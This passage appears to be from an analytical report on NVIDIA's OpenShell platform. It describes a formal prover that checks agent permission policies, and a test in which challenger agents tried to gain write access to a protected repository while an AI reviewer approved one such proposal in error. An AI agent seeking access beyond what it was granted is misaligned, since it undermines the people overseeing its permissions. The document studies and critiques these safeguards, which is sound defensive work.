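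OpenShell also has a prover, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes as using formal logic to verify the permissions that policies give to agents. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the method for NVIDIA. A basic use is to ask whether a new policy stays within a fixed limit. The prover searches for a request *r* that the new policy permits and the limit forbids:

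∃*r*: New(*r*) ∧ ¬Limit(*r*)

If no such request exists, the new policy stays within the limit for every request the policy model can represent, including those nobody thought to test.

In the experiment, an AI reviewer judged the proposals while challenger agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. The test consisted of ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. Biometric Update reports that the reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The title of an August note on NVIDIA's research site, probably the company's own account of the test, describes the work as an "adversarial prototype".

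The result shows that a second check can catch a reviewer's mistake, which is a good reason not to let an AI reviewer's approval take effect directly. But this happened only once, and the proposal was malformed. If OpenShell rejected the proposal because of its format, it might have accepted a well-formed one for the same access.

The error rate that matters is the share of dangerous proposals that the reviewer approved. That share can't be calculated from the reported one mistake in 416 decisions, because the published figures don't include the number of dangerous proposals. They also don't include the number of reasonable requests the reviewer refused, which is needed because a reviewer that refused everything would have fully protected the repository.

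Twelve sessions are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample of such attacks, the absence of a successful write would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22 percent per session. NVIDIA tested its own product, and an outside team with other challengers might get a different result. The challengers were also trying to gain access they didn't have, so the test doesn't show how OpenShell would handle an agent that had permission to write to the repository and wrote the wrong thing.
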